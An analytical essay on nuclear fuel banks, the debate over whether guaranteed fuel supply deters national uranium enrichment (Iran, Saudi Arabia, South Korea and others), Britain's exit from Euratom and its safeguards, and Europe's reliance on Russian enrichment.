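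The model agreement in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) has large exceptions. The supplier's government can suspend the licence if its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" require it, and can then demand the uranium back. Those standards include national law, and the text doesn't limit them to the ones in force at signature. If a supplier's parliament passed a law like the American Act of 1978, the government could probably stop deliveries without breaking its promise.

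The guarantee also lasts at most three years, although the customer's promises about peaceful use, reprocessing and returning material continue after it expires. Harvey still sees some value in the arrangement, because if the IAEA has confirmed that a customer meets the conditions, a supplier that refuses to deliver will find it harder to deny that its reasons are political.

| Scheme | Owner | Place | Size | Trigger | Possible veto |
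|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA LEU Bank | IAEA | Oskemen, Kazakhstan | 90 t of uranium hexafluoride | Exceptional disruption, with no other source available | The Board, if it has a safeguards issue open; Russia or China could obstruct transit |
| Angarsk reserve | Russia until the handover | Angarsk, Russia | 120 t of uranium hexafluoride | Disruption for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial | The Board, as above; Russia, by breaking its promise to export |
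| American Assured Fuel Supply | US government | United States | About 230 t of LEU | Disruption of supply | US government |
| Nuclear Fuel Assurance | No common stock | The supplier's own plants | Whatever the contract covers | None; it is meant to prevent a political interruption | The supplier's government, under its obligations or export standards |

### How much fuel the banks hold

The 90 tonnes in Kazakhstan include the weight of the fluorine. A molecule of uranium hexafluoride has one uranium atom, with a mass of about 238, and six fluorine atoms with a mass of 19 each:

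$$90 \times \frac{238}{238 + 6 \times 19} \approx 61 \text{ tonnes of uranium}$$

Reactors in the European Union loaded fuel containing 1,795 tonnes of uranium in 2025, so the bank could have supplied them for about 12 days. By the same calculation, the Angarsk reserve holds 81 tonnes of uranium, enough for 16 to 17 days. Rauf compares the three refuellings the bank could supply with the more than 380 that the market supplies each year.

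The bank is much more useful for a single reactor. Its stock is enough to fill the core of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor from empty, or to refuel a running one three times, which the IAEA equates to powering a large city for three years. Rosatom described the 120-tonne Angarsk reserve as two full loads, but by the IAEA's measure it would be only one and a third. Reactors also differ in the enrichment they need, so Rauf's illustrative stock for serving as many designs as possible has roughly 55 tonnes enriched to 4.95%, 31 tonnes at 3.20% and a few tonnes at 1.60%.

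The bank is small because the Board insisted that it not distort the commercial market. It suits a country with one or two reactors, which would also gain least from building an enrichment plant to fuel them. It would do much less for a country like Ukraine, which had 15 reactors in 2011. If each needed refuelling once a year, the bank would last about ten weeks. The IAEA's criteria, unlike the Euratom Treaty, contain no rule for dividing the stock if several countries apply at once.

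Even a small bank holds a lot of material by the standards of weapons inspectors. With Rauf's mixture, the stock would contain about 2.5 tonnes of uranium-235, or 34 of the IAEA's significant quantities for LEU. Since the banks are open to countries with their own centrifuges, the main protection is the buyer's promise not to enrich the uranium further, and IAEA inspectors would have to verify that the buyer keeps it.

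## 2010 to 2026: Whether guaranteed fuel has discouraged national enrichment

According to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, no country had ever asked for uranium from the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan as of the last public comment by the plant that stores it. There appear to have been no withdrawals between then and December 2026, and none from Russia's reserve at Angarsk either. But the banks were mainly meant to discourage new enrichment plants, and the lack of withdrawals does not show whether any country changed its plans.

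### What an unused reserve can show

Supporters compare the banks to insurance, which can be useful even if the holder never makes a claim, because it may make them willing to take a risk they would otherwise avoid. On this view, some governments choose not to enrich uranium partly because they know the banks' fuel is available.

The rival view, close to that of the IAEA's experts in 2005, is that few governments worried about losing their fuel supply. If so, the banks would go unused even if governments knew about them.

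The comparison with insurance is weakest on who pays. Donors paid for the IAEA's bank, and Russia paid for the reserve at Angarsk. People who buy insurance show that they want the cover, but the states that could use these stocks neither sign up nor pay anything until they need uranium, so there is no list of governments that have planned around the guarantee.

No cut-off has qualified for the bank's fuel since late 2019, but that is also weak evidence about how often countries lose their fuel. Even if there were a one in ten chance of a qualifying cut-off each year, the chance of seven years without one would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

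### What five countries wanted

A better test is to look at countries that had a choice about enrichment and ask what they were after.

| Country | Working power reactors | Decision on enrichment | Source of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 4 | Renounced it in its 2009 agreement with the United States | Contracts with several foreign companies |
| Iran | 1 | Began a centrifuge programme in the 1980s | Russia |
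| Saudi Arabia | None | Wants it, and agreed in 2026 to study it with the United States | None needed yet |
| South Korea | About 26 | Promised in 1992 to do without it, and now wants it | Foreign companies |
| Brazil | 2 | Developed centrifuges in the 1980s and opened a commercial plant in 2006 | Foreign companies and its own plant |

A country's interest in enrichment does not always match its number of reactors, though it should if worry about fuel were the main reason to enrich. South Korea has many reactors and wants to enrich, but Saudi Arabia wants to enrich and has no power reactors, and the UAE gave up enrichment while planning four.

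The UAE is the best example for supporters of the banks, since it renounced enrichment and Jawerth lists it among the IAEA bank's donors. However, its agreement with the United States took effect a year before the Board approved the bank and ten years before any uranium arrived. In return for its promise, the UAE got American co-operation and a quick start on its reactors. These benefits were probably reason enough, since it could buy fuel on the open market.

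Iran had a foreign supplier and enriched anyway. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026) gives the IAEA's figures for Iran's stock on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites:

- 6,024 kg of uranium enriched to at most 5%
- 184 kg enriched to at most 20%
- 441 kg enriched to at most 60%

The first amount is less than a third of what a large power reactor uses in a year, although Iran had shipped out most of an earlier stock under the 2015 nuclear deal. The 60% uranium is the hardest to explain as fuel, because none of Iran's reactors uses it. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity", and Iran has already done about 98% of the work needed to enrich it to weapons grade. It makes more sense as a weapons option or a bargaining chip. RFE/RL's *Who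 Would Take Iran's Uranium?* (2026) reports that Iran values the stock as leverage over Washington.

Iran did have one real supply problem, which was fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor. The reactor makes medical isotopes and needs uranium enriched to 20%. Talks about buying new fuel broke down in 2009, and Iran began enriching to that level itself in February 2010. Neither bank could have supplied the fuel, since they hold nothing enriched above 4.95%. Iran would probably not have qualified for the IAEA's bank either, because the agency's Board of Governors has had Iran's safeguards record under review for most of the time since 2003.

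Saudi Arabia's reasons for seeking enrichment have little to do with a shortage of fuel. In January 2023 its energy minister said the country planned to develop "the entire nuclear fuel cycle", and that September Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman repeated that the country would need a nuclear weapon if Iran obtained one. Both statements appear in the Arms Control Association's *Trump's Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal Compromises Essential Nonproliferation Guardrails* (2026). The commercial case looks weak because a large reactor would need less than 1% of the enrichment that Urenco can already supply, so a Saudi plant would have to win export orders away from established companies or depend on subsidies.

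The United States has nevertheless offered Saudi Arabia a path to enrichment. Under an agreement signed in July 2026, the two countries will spend two years studying whether a Saudi plant would be commercially viable. If so, the United States could build one as a "black box", so that the Saudis would not see the technology inside. This resembles the arrangement for Urenco's plant in New Mexico. The plant could enrich to just under 5% at first, and to 20% after another study and written agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back and Looking Ahead* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that after ten years Saudi Arabia could enrich on its own or with another country's help, even if Washington objected.

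Members of Congress introduced resolutions in both houses to block the agreement (Zengerle, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026; Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On 3 December, AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, still expected the agreement to take effect that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). The White House says co-operation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia also joins the Abraham Accords, which normalise relations with Israel, but the agreement's text contains no such condition.

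More than two dozen non-proliferation experts, including the former IAEA head Hans Blix, urged Congress in September to reject or modify the agreement. They objected that it does not require the IAEA's additional protocol and that the United States had never before given enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. Their letter does not mention the fuel banks. Guaranteed fuel probably has little influence on such decisions if even opponents of a new enrichment plant do not point to it as the alternative.

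The Saudi agreement could also undo the UAE's promise. In 2009 the United States assured the UAE that no other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons would get better terms, so the UAE could now ask to reopen its own agreement.

South Korea has the strongest supply argument for enriching its own uranium, because it runs a large fleet of reactors on imported enriched uranium. It also exports reactors and would like to sell fuel with them, and it resents that Japan may enrich and reprocess while it may not. Opinion polls regularly find majority support for South Korean nuclear weapons, though the government says it wants enrichment only for civil use. In November 2025 the United States announced support for a process leading to civil enrichment in South Korea. The IAEA's bank could refuel about three of the country's reactors once, so it is hardly a substitute for national enrichment.

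Brazil had been enriching uranium for over 30 years by the time the IAEA's bank opened, but its history shows what an earlier bank might have achieved. In 1974 the United States stopped guaranteeing enrichment for Brazil's planned reactors, and the next year Brazil made a deal with West Germany that was meant to include enrichment technology. A credible reserve might have weakened the case for that deal. It would have done less to discourage the secret programme that the armed forces started later in the decade, which produced Brazil's centrifuges, because the navy wanted fuel for submarines and some officers wanted the option of a bomb.

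There is no good evidence that either bank influenced any of these five decisions. Guaranteed fuel would have been most relevant to Brazil in the 1970s, before either bank existed. It is relevant to South Korea now, but the banks are too small to meet that country's needs.

### Iran's talks over a shared plant and its stockpile

Negotiators have tried to go beyond guaranteed fuel by offering Iran a share in an enrichment plant. On 11 May 2025, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi proposed a consortium of Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, possibly with American involvement, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States denied discussing a joint venture. At the end of the month, however, the United States sent Iran a written proposal that included a regional consortium, an idea it took from Oman (Axios'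 *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025)).

The United States wanted the plant outside Iran. A senior Iranian official said in *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (Axios, 2025) that a consortium inside Iran might be worth considering, but that one abroad was "certainly doomed to fail". One possible compromise was an island in the Gulf. Middle East Eye mentioned Kish and Qeshm, which belong to Iran, and three others that Iran occupies and the UAE claims. On 4 June Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei rejected the American proposal, saying that a halt to enrichment inside Iran was out of the question (Sinaiee, *Island vibes?*, 2025).

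Iran wanted an arrangement like Urenco, with a plant on its own territory, while the United States wanted one closer to Eurodif, with the plant abroad. Iran's experience with Eurodif made it unlikely to rely on a foreign plant. But Iran could have seized a plant built in Iran, and it already knew how to run the centrifuges. Foreign staff on site would at least have made a seizure obvious.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Responsible Statecraft argued afterwards that the war had made a consortium the best way forward, partly because neighbours with a stake in Iran's programme would give it some protection from attack. This is a plausible reason for Iran to want partners, but a fuel bank offers no such protection. Iran then kept inspectors out of the bombed plants, so the IAEA could not verify whether enrichment had stopped (Associated Press'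 *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026)).

In Geneva on 26 February 2026, the United States demanded that Iran dismantle its three main nuclear sites, hand over its enriched uranium and accept permanent limits. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reports that Iran refused but offered options that included a pause of several years or enrichment to only 1.5%. Officials described another version of the offer to the Arms Control Association, in which Iran would pause enrichment and then enrich only what its planned reactors needed, up to 20%, without building a stockpile.

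The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, later told reporters that he had offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors. By his account, Iran called the offer "an assault on our dignity", and he concluded that it only wanted to enrich. The Arms Control Association replied that Iran regards enrichment as a sovereign right and had little reason to trust the United States, which had left the 2015 deal and bombed Iran during earlier talks. Congress could also have blocked the fuel.

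This is the closest there has been to a direct test of whether guaranteed fuel can replace enrichment, and the guarantee did not replace it. It was a poor test of the fuel banks, though, because the guarantee came from a single hostile government, and an offer from the IAEA would have been easier to believe. But if Iran objected because it felt its dignity was at stake, a more reliable supplier would not have removed the objection.

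The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Araghchi says fighting resumed after 15 days. The deadline passed on 17 August without a deal. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran*, saw no concerted Iranian effort to rebuild the nuclear programme at that point. On 5 December Araghchi said Iran would return to talks if it was confident that Washington was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The Strait of Hormuz was still closed and the American naval blockade still in place.

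Much of the argument is now about Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, most of which is probably intact in underground stores that the bombing made inaccessible. Russia has repeatedly offered to take it (Shafaq News' *Iran, US postpone enriched uranium talks to later negotiation stage*). In May 2026 Kazakhstan told IAEA head Rafael Grossi that it was willing to take the uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026).

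The IAEA's bank there stores only low-enriched uranium. Davenport (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, suggests diluting the 60% uranium inside Iran and then perhaps sending it to the bank. If Iran used natural uranium to dilute it to 4.95%, the result would be

$$441 \times \frac{60 - 0.711}{4.95 - 0.711} \approx 6{,}200 \text{ kg}$$

This is about a tenth of the uranium in the bank, so the bank could easily take it. Helping to confine dangerous material would be a different purpose from the one the bank's founders gave it, and possibly a more useful one.

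Iran has not agreed. In November Araghchi said that Iran would negotiate over the 60% uranium but would not send it abroad, while the United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment (webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026)). In March he had said that Iran was prepared to dilute the stock. Diluting it inside Iran would avoid the dispute over exporting it, but Iran could enrich the uranium again if it still had working centrifuges.

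### What would count as evidence

Five countries are too few to settle whether guaranteed fuel discourages enrichment. The banks became available to all eligible IAEA members at once, so there is no control group of similar countries without the guarantee. Countries also made most of the important decisions before the banks existed. Very few countries start enriching uranium in any decade, so even a long period with no newcomers would be weak evidence that the guarantee had discouraged them.

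Government papers would be better evidence. If they showed that a country had considered an enrichment plant and dropped the idea partly because of the bank, that would be a clear success, especially if the country had the money and engineers to build one. It would also help to know whether power companies hold smaller stocks of fuel because the banks exist, since that would show that the companies trust the banks.

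The best test of the guarantee would be a supplier cutting off a country's fuel for political reasons. If the IAEA then delivered uranium over a powerful member's objections, other countries would have reason to trust the guarantee. They would have reason to build their own enrichment plants if the IAEA refused a country with a good safeguards record, or took so long that a reactor had to shut down.

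For now, the main argument for the banks is that they cost little, so they are worth funding if there is even a small chance that one will lead a country not to enrich. That gives little reason to expect that more banks would do much to limit proliferation.

### Objections to the banks

The banks do not cover fuel fabrication, so they would not help a country that lost its only fabricator. This is a serious gap in the guarantee but a poor argument for national enrichment, because a country with its own centrifuges would also need a fabricator. Fabrication plants for low-enriched fuel cannot make weapons material, so governments could build them, or store finished assemblies, without alarming their neighbours.

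Critics also point out that governments can still block deliveries by keeping a safeguards issue open before the Board. Defenders reply that the IAEA could hardly send uranium to a country it suspects of cheating. That is true, but it means the guarantee is weakest for the countries whose enrichment causes most concern, most obviously Iran.

The objection that the banks preserve two classes of state is harder to answer. Users formally keep their right to enrich, but in practice countries that already have enrichment plants keep them, while others are encouraged to buy fuel. The IAEA's experts suggested in 2005 that national plants could become multinational, which would have required concessions from both groups, but the established enrichers have shown little interest in giving up control. The Saudi agreement makes the distinction look even more arbitrary, because the United States may build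 an enrichment plant in a country whose leader has talked of acquiring nuclear weapons, while telling Iran that it must never enrich again.

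## 2016 to 2026: Britain's withdrawal from Euratom

When Britain voted in June 2016 to leave the European Union, few people realised how much the decision would affect particular sectors, including nuclear power, according to *BREXATOM* (2019). Euratom had inspected all of Britain's civil nuclear sites since 1973, and it owned most of the enriched uranium and plutonium there. No member state had left before, so Britain's departure is the only real test of what happens to jointly owned material when a large member leaves.

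### Why leaving the EU meant leaving Euratom

Euratom has its own treaty and is legally separate from the EU, but the two share a court, a Commission and a Council. The British government concluded that Britain could not leave the EU and stay in Euratom. On 1 February 2017 the Brexit minister David Jones told Parliament that the shared institutions made them "uniquely legally joined" (Lowry, *United Kingdom discusses implications of its departure from Euratom treaty*, 2017). In a white paper that month, the government added that references to the EU in British law include Euratom (Arms Control Association, *Brexit Has Nuclear Consequences for UK*). The EU's negotiators also thought Britain had to leave both (Dalton, *Position Paper Confirms UK Will Quit Euratom Nuclear Treaty*, 2017).

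Södersten argued that Britain could legally have stayed in Euratom while leaving the EU. Article 106a of the Euratom Treaty applies several provisions of the EU treaties to Euratom, including Article 50, which lets a member state withdraw. It also provides that references to the Union in those provisions mean Euratom. On this reading, a state can withdraw from either organisation without leaving the other.

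The counterargument is that Euratom has depended on the EU's institutional rules since 2009 and can no longer function without them. Södersten accepted that partial membership would be awkward. The shared institutions would need British members for Euratom business but not for EU business, and many laws are based on both treaties. The other member states might also have objected.

Södersten has the better legal argument, and the wording of Britain's notice fits it. According to the preamble to the Withdrawal Agreement, as published by the UK government, Britain gave notice on 29 March 2017 that it intended to leave both the EU and Euratom. Britain would hardly have needed to mention Euratom if leaving the EU had been enough to leave Euratom too.

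Politics probably mattered more than the law. According to the Institute for Government, Euratom membership crossed two of the government's "red lines" because it meant accepting the European Court of Justice and free movement for nuclear specialists. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Fallout from Euratom scare stories shouldn’t be allowed to derail Brexit* also treats these as a bigger obstacle than the legal question, though it says negotiators could find a way round them. Few people seem to have wanted to leave Euratom for its own sake. Jesse Norman, the energy minister, called leaving a "regrettable necessity".

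### What lapsed and what replaced it

In July 2017 the Nuclear Industry Association, the industry's trade body, set out how much Britain had to replace before its planned departure in March 2019. Its *NIA comment on European Commission position paper on nuclear materials* (2017) asked for associate membership of Euratom or at least a transitional period. Britain left at the end of January 2020 with a transitional period that kept Euratom's rules in force until 31 December. The later exit and the transition together gave officials about 21 months more than they had expected.

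| What lapsed | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| Community ownership of enriched uranium and plutonium | Ordinary ownership by the previous holders |
| Inspections and sanctions by the European Commission | A domestic system under the British nuclear regulator |
| The three-way safeguards agreement with Euratom and the IAEA | An agreement and additional protocol between Britain and the IAEA |
| Euratom's agreements with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | Britain's own agreement with each country |
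| The Supply Agency's role in contracts | Contracts that British companies sign without the Agency |
| Membership of the common nuclear market | A co-operation agreement with Euratom |

Nuclear Engineering International's *Exiting Euratom* explains that Britain had relied on Euratom's agreements to trade with all four countries. A gap in the supplier agreements could have stopped trade at once, as happened in early 1996 when the American agreement with Euratom lapsed.

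The agreement between Britain and Euratom was easier to justify because neither side had to bring the other up to its standards. The preamble in the Council of the EU's 2020 text recognises that the two had reached "a comparable advanced level" in the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

British companies also had contracts that the Supply Agency had approved. In *Existing contracts for the supply of nuclear material*, the UK government asked for these to stay valid without new approval. The Euratom articles of the Withdrawal Agreement contain no such guarantee.

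Britain did not replace every part of its Euratom membership with a new agreement. It decided against associate membership of Euratom's research programme and announced £650 million for its own fusion research up to 2027, according to Murray's *Government announces £650m nuclear fusion R&D programme*.

### Who got the plutonium

Article 83 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020) ended the Community's ownership of enriched uranium and plutonium in Britain when the transition finished on 31 December 2020. Ownership passed to whoever already had the unlimited right to use the material, so a British power company came to own the Euratom uranium it already held.

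The new owners did not have to pay for the Community's title to a very large stock of plutonium, which had never had any monetary value as a title. Under Article 84, however, Britain had to pay for the equipment the Community had used to inspect the plutonium, at its value in the EU's accounts for 2020.

Britain has more civilian plutonium than France. Although the stocks have changed somewhat since 2020, the Community probably lost title to more than half of its separated plutonium at once when Britain withdrew.

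In 1978 the Court of Justice said that the Community, as owner, kept the ultimate right to dispose of fissile material. The Community did not use that right to keep any of the material when Britain left. It is hard to see how it could have, since the plutonium was in guarded British stores and no European body had the means to remove it. The Community's ownership did put the subject on the negotiating agenda. The UK government's position paper, *Nuclear materials and safeguards issues* (2017), dealt with ownership of the material and responsibility for it, but all that remained to negotiate was how to transfer legal title.

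Britain was an easy case because it was friendly, already had nuclear weapons and wanted an orderly exit. A government that left Euratom to build a bomb would give the Community a much stronger reason to insist on its title to the fissile material, but the Community would still have no way of taking possession of it.

#### Material that EU companies kept in Britain

The Community also lost its title to material in Britain that companies or governments in other member states had the right to use. Article 83 nevertheless lets it exercise any of the rights that ownership under the Euratom Treaty would have given it. It can require the holder to deposit the material with the Supply Agency or in a store that the Commission can supervise. It also has the right to conclude contracts for supplying the material to anyone in Britain or outside the EU. The holder needs authorisation from its own government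 to export the material to a non-member country.

A German company that had plutonium at Sellafield when the transition ended now owns it outright. But it cannot sell the plutonium to a British buyer on its own, because the Supply Agency still has the right to conclude that contract. The stated aim is to protect the common supply policy and the nuclear common market. The negotiators evidently thought the Community needed these powers more than the title, and they showed that it could keep the powers without owning the material. Enforcing the powers would be harder than before, since the material is in a country where the Commission no longer has inspectors.

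Plutonium that Britain had separated for customers outside the Community, such as Japanese power companies, was probably never Community property, so Article 83 did not change who owned it.

#### Conditions from foreign suppliers

Foreign suppliers' conditions continued to apply after the Community's ownership ended. Article 82 requires Britain to fulfil Euratom's obligations to other countries for material in Britain at the end of the transition, or to agree on a different arrangement with the country concerned. Uranium that Canada had sold for peaceful use therefore stayed subject to Canadian conditions. A supplier can refuse further sales if a buyer ignores its terms, but Euratom had nothing comparable to withhold from a departing member.

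### Inspection by the British regulator

Power Technology quotes the minister Richard Harrington's promise that the British government's own safeguards would have "coverage and effectiveness equivalent to that currently provided by Euratom". Article 81 of the Withdrawal Agreement made this a legal duty. The article refers to the safeguards that Euratom provided in Britain, and Euratom no longer provides any there. It is therefore most naturally read as requiring Britain to match the standard of 2020, but not later improvements.

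The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 gave the government the power to set up a domestic safeguards system (NS Energy's *What is Euratom?*). Detailed regulations followed in 2019, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated nuclear safety, took over safeguards.

It was a big job for a national regulator. Euratom carried out 216 inspections in Britain in 2014, about 18% of its total. The law firm Burges Salmon (2017) reports that British sites took up more than a quarter of the Commission's safeguards time that year. The average inspection in Britain must therefore have taken at least 50% longer than one elsewhere, which is unsurprising given the size of Sellafield. Södersten gives Euratom's safeguards budget for 2014 as €20.5 million. If spending was proportional to inspectors' time, inspecting Britain cost at least €5 million a year.

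ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes a system that formally covers the whole civil nuclear industry. Operators report on 67 accounting areas, and about 130 small holders, mostly universities, research centres and small businesses, come under lighter rules. ONR assessed every accounting report it received and sent the IAEA more than a thousand reports, containing about 500,000 lines of data.

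In 2025, ONR carried out 20 on-site inspections in Britain and the IAEA carried out 31, together less than a quarter of the number Euratom made in 2014. The number fell partly because Britain has stopped reprocessing spent fuel and has closed several reactors. ONR also does some of its checking from documents. The fall alone doesn't prove that Britain has broken Article 81, but it makes the promise of equivalent effectiveness hard to accept without further evidence.

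ONR found few serious problems. In 2025 it rated 18 of its 20 inspections green, meaning it took no formal action, and two amber, meaning the operator had gaps to fix. In 2024 it had rated 25 green and one amber, according to its *Safeguards Annual Report 2024*. It completed two assessments of operators' plans for controlling and accounting for material in 2025 and rated both amber, but was satisfied that the operators were closing the gaps.

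The change of system also created some mismatches between the records at British sites and the accounts that ONR sends to the IAEA. ONR says these arise when staff convert figures between formats, because the domestic rules differ from the IAEA's. The explanation is believable, but inspectors would also expect mismatches if material were missing, so the IAEA has to spend time understanding them.

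#### What Britain no longer has

Under Euratom, foreign inspectors could visit every civil nuclear site in Britain. In 2025, the IAEA chose only four facilities at two sites for inspection. A British regulator checks all the other civil sites. Britain's agreement with the IAEA is a voluntary offer, as is usual for a nuclear-weapon state, and Burges Salmon explains that inspecting every site would be too expensive. The IAEA prefers to spend its limited money on countries without nuclear weapons.

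Outside enforcement is also weaker. The Commission can no longer sanction British operators or take the government to court. The IAEA can withdraw its assistance or go to the UN Security Council, but Britain has a veto there. The EU could complain that Britain was breaking Article 81, but it would have to make its case without its own inspectors in Britain.

Södersten predicted a "significant downscaling" of safeguards in Britain but thought calling this a proliferation risk would be an overstatement. That still seems right, because Britain already has enough military plutonium and no reason to secretly take more from its power industry. Losing Euratom safeguards would matter more in a country without nuclear weapons, although the IAEA would have to cover all of that country's nuclear material.

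### The stock at Sellafield

Britain's 116.8 tonnes of civilian plutonium equals about 14,600 IAEA significant quantities, and protecting it from theft will be a problem for decades, whoever owns it. Staff at Sellafield will remove cans of plutonium from their present stores, repackage or treat them, and move them to a newer building for long-term storage. The treatment plant is due to start operating in 2028.

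ONR reports that the government and the IAEA have agreed to add the newer store to the list of places the agency inspects, so that the present quantity of separated plutonium stays under IAEA safeguards during the move. International inspection of a can now depends on whether its building is listed. Under Euratom, a can moved from one civil building to another stayed under international inspection because Euratom inspected them all.

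### Drifting apart and moving closer

British and EU safeguards rules are diverging. The EU replaced its regulation in July 2025, and Britain consulted on changes to its rules that autumn. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* describes a switch to the IAEA's questionnaires on plant design and an effort to minimise demands on operators. Using the agency's forms should make it easier to work with other countries, but it also means giving up a practice Britain inherited from Euratom. ONR hoped the new rules would take effect during 2026.

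Political relations between Britain and the EU have become closer. At a summit on 20 November 2026, the two sides again promised "full, timely and faithful implementation" of the Withdrawal Agreement, which includes the settlement on fissile material (Council of the EU, *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom*, 2026). *The ‘Goldilocks’ reset of UK/EU relations* (Peers, 2026) describes new treaties under which Britain will follow some EU law again, in areas such as food standards and carbon trading.

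Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to spend the next 12 months looking at models for a closer relationship with the EU. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband has said that informal talks with Brussels will include the possibility of rejoining, according to *British minister does not rule out EU membership* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

Every EU member also belongs to Euratom, so Britain would presumably have to rejoin both. The Community would then own Britain's civil plutonium again.

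## 1991 to 2026: Dependence on Russian enrichment and fuel

For Euratom's remaining members, dependence on Russia was a bigger problem than Britain's departure, which hardly affected their fuel supply. In 2025, three years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian plants still did almost a quarter of the enrichment for the EU's power companies. This is awkward for the Supply Agency, which has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear material and has tried since the early 1990s to limit purchases from Russia and its neighbours.

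### Cheap uranium and the ceilings of the 1990s

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its successor states had a lot of uranium to sell and needed foreign currency. According to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 1999*, mines produced about 31,000 tonnes of uranium that year while reactors needed about 60,000, and old stocks filled the gap. Power companies had just lost their protected electricity markets and wanted to cut costs. That year they paid an average of €24.75 per kilogram for uranium bought for immediate delivery and €34.75 under long-term contracts.

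The Agency worried that cheap imports would leave Europe dependent on one region, so it set two informal ceilings. One capped natural uranium from the former Soviet republics at about a quarter of each company's needs, and the other capped enrichment from Russia at slightly less than a fifth.

The former Soviet republics' share of uranium deliveries nevertheless rose from 23% in 1992 to 43% in 1996, and was still 35% in 1999. Part of the explanation is that the Agency compared purchases with reactors' needs, and companies were buying less than they needed because they were running down their stocks. Measured against the uranium in fuel loaded that year, the 1999 share was only 26%. The 1996 purchases are harder to excuse, because they came to 6,800 tonnes, which would have been 35% even of the larger amount that reactors used in 1999.

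The policy also had many exceptions. A company could use several years' allowance at once, and very small users could exceed theirs. Contracts signed before the policy began, or before a country joined the EU, did not count toward the allowance. European enrichment companies were meanwhile sending their depleted tails to Russia, where plants enriched them back to the level of natural uranium. Power companies could buy this material without limit as long as a plant in the Community enriched it further.

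Another exception covered natural uranium linked to the dismantling of Russian warheads. By the end of 1999, Russia had diluted 75 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons and shipped it to the United States as reactor fuel. If it was originally 90% enriched, that was about 2,700 of the IAEA's significant quantities. The Euratom Supply Agency supported the scheme partly to aid non-proliferation, although very little of the related uranium reached Europe. Euratom's two aims conflicted here, because a strict limit on Russian supplies would have made it harder to sell material from warheads.

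### The Lippe-Ems case

In 1993, the German company Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems (KLE) signed a contract with British Nuclear Fuels for 400 tonnes of uranium, enough to supply a large reactor for two to three years. The low price made the Agency suspicious, and when it asked about the uranium's origin, British Nuclear Fuels replied that it would probably be Russian. The Agency barred former Soviet uranium from the contract, and KLE challenged the policy.

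KLE argued that the treaty did not authorise a diversification policy and that the Agency had to sign any contract whose paperwork was correct. It also complained that the Agency had never told companies their quotas, and that emergency stocks would protect supply at less cost to buyers. The European Commission rejected these arguments in February 1994. It reasoned that an unconditional signature would have given KLE a privileged position over other buyers, which Article 52 of the treaty forbids. Emergency stocks were a matter for the Commission and the Council, so their absence did not make the Agency's decision unlawful.

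KLE had a point about transparency, because a company cannot easily plan around a limit that officials apply case by case. The Commission saw the vagueness of a "20-25 %" share as an advantage because it left room for individual circumstances. KLE's wider argument was weaker, because the Agency's exclusive right to conclude contracts would be pointless if it had to sign every valid one.

The lower European court ruled against KLE in February 1997. It found that diversification, prices below market level and the ban on privileged positions were each sufficient grounds for the Agency's decision. The Court of Justice dismissed KLE's appeal on 22 April 1999, in Case C-161/97 P. It considered only the part of the appeal about diversification, which it ruled inadmissible because KLE had merely repeated its earlier arguments. But it added that the treaty allowed the Agency to treat a group of countries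 as one source. It also confirmed that the Agency has "a broad discretion", and that courts should interfere only if the Agency makes an obvious error or misuses its powers.

After 1999, the Agency could lawfully refuse to let a company buy too much uranium from one region. It had less power over enrichment, because companies only have to notify it of contracts for enrichment services. Enrichment is where Europe most needs to reduce its dependence. Greenpeace told the news site Brussels Signal that it considered dependence on conversion and enrichment more serious than dependence on ore (*Will EU replace reliance on Russian gas with reliance on Russian uranium?*, 2025).

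### Fuel for Russian-designed reactors

Some European reactors also depend on Russia for finished fuel assemblies. Bulgaria, Czechia, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia operate VVERs, pressurised water reactors of Russian design. All but Finland joined the EU in 2004 or later, with Russian contracts already in place. VVER assemblies are hexagonal, so they are not interchangeable with the square assemblies used in Western reactors. Traditionally, a Russian supplier sold the uranium, conversion, enrichment and fabrication as a package.

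A VVER operator could therefore have plenty of French or British enriched uranium and still be unable to refuel. This is also the main limitation of the IAEA's fuel bank. To switch suppliers, the operator needs a company that can design a compatible assembly and has a production line for it. The national regulator then has to license the new fuel, and the operator may have to adapt the plant.

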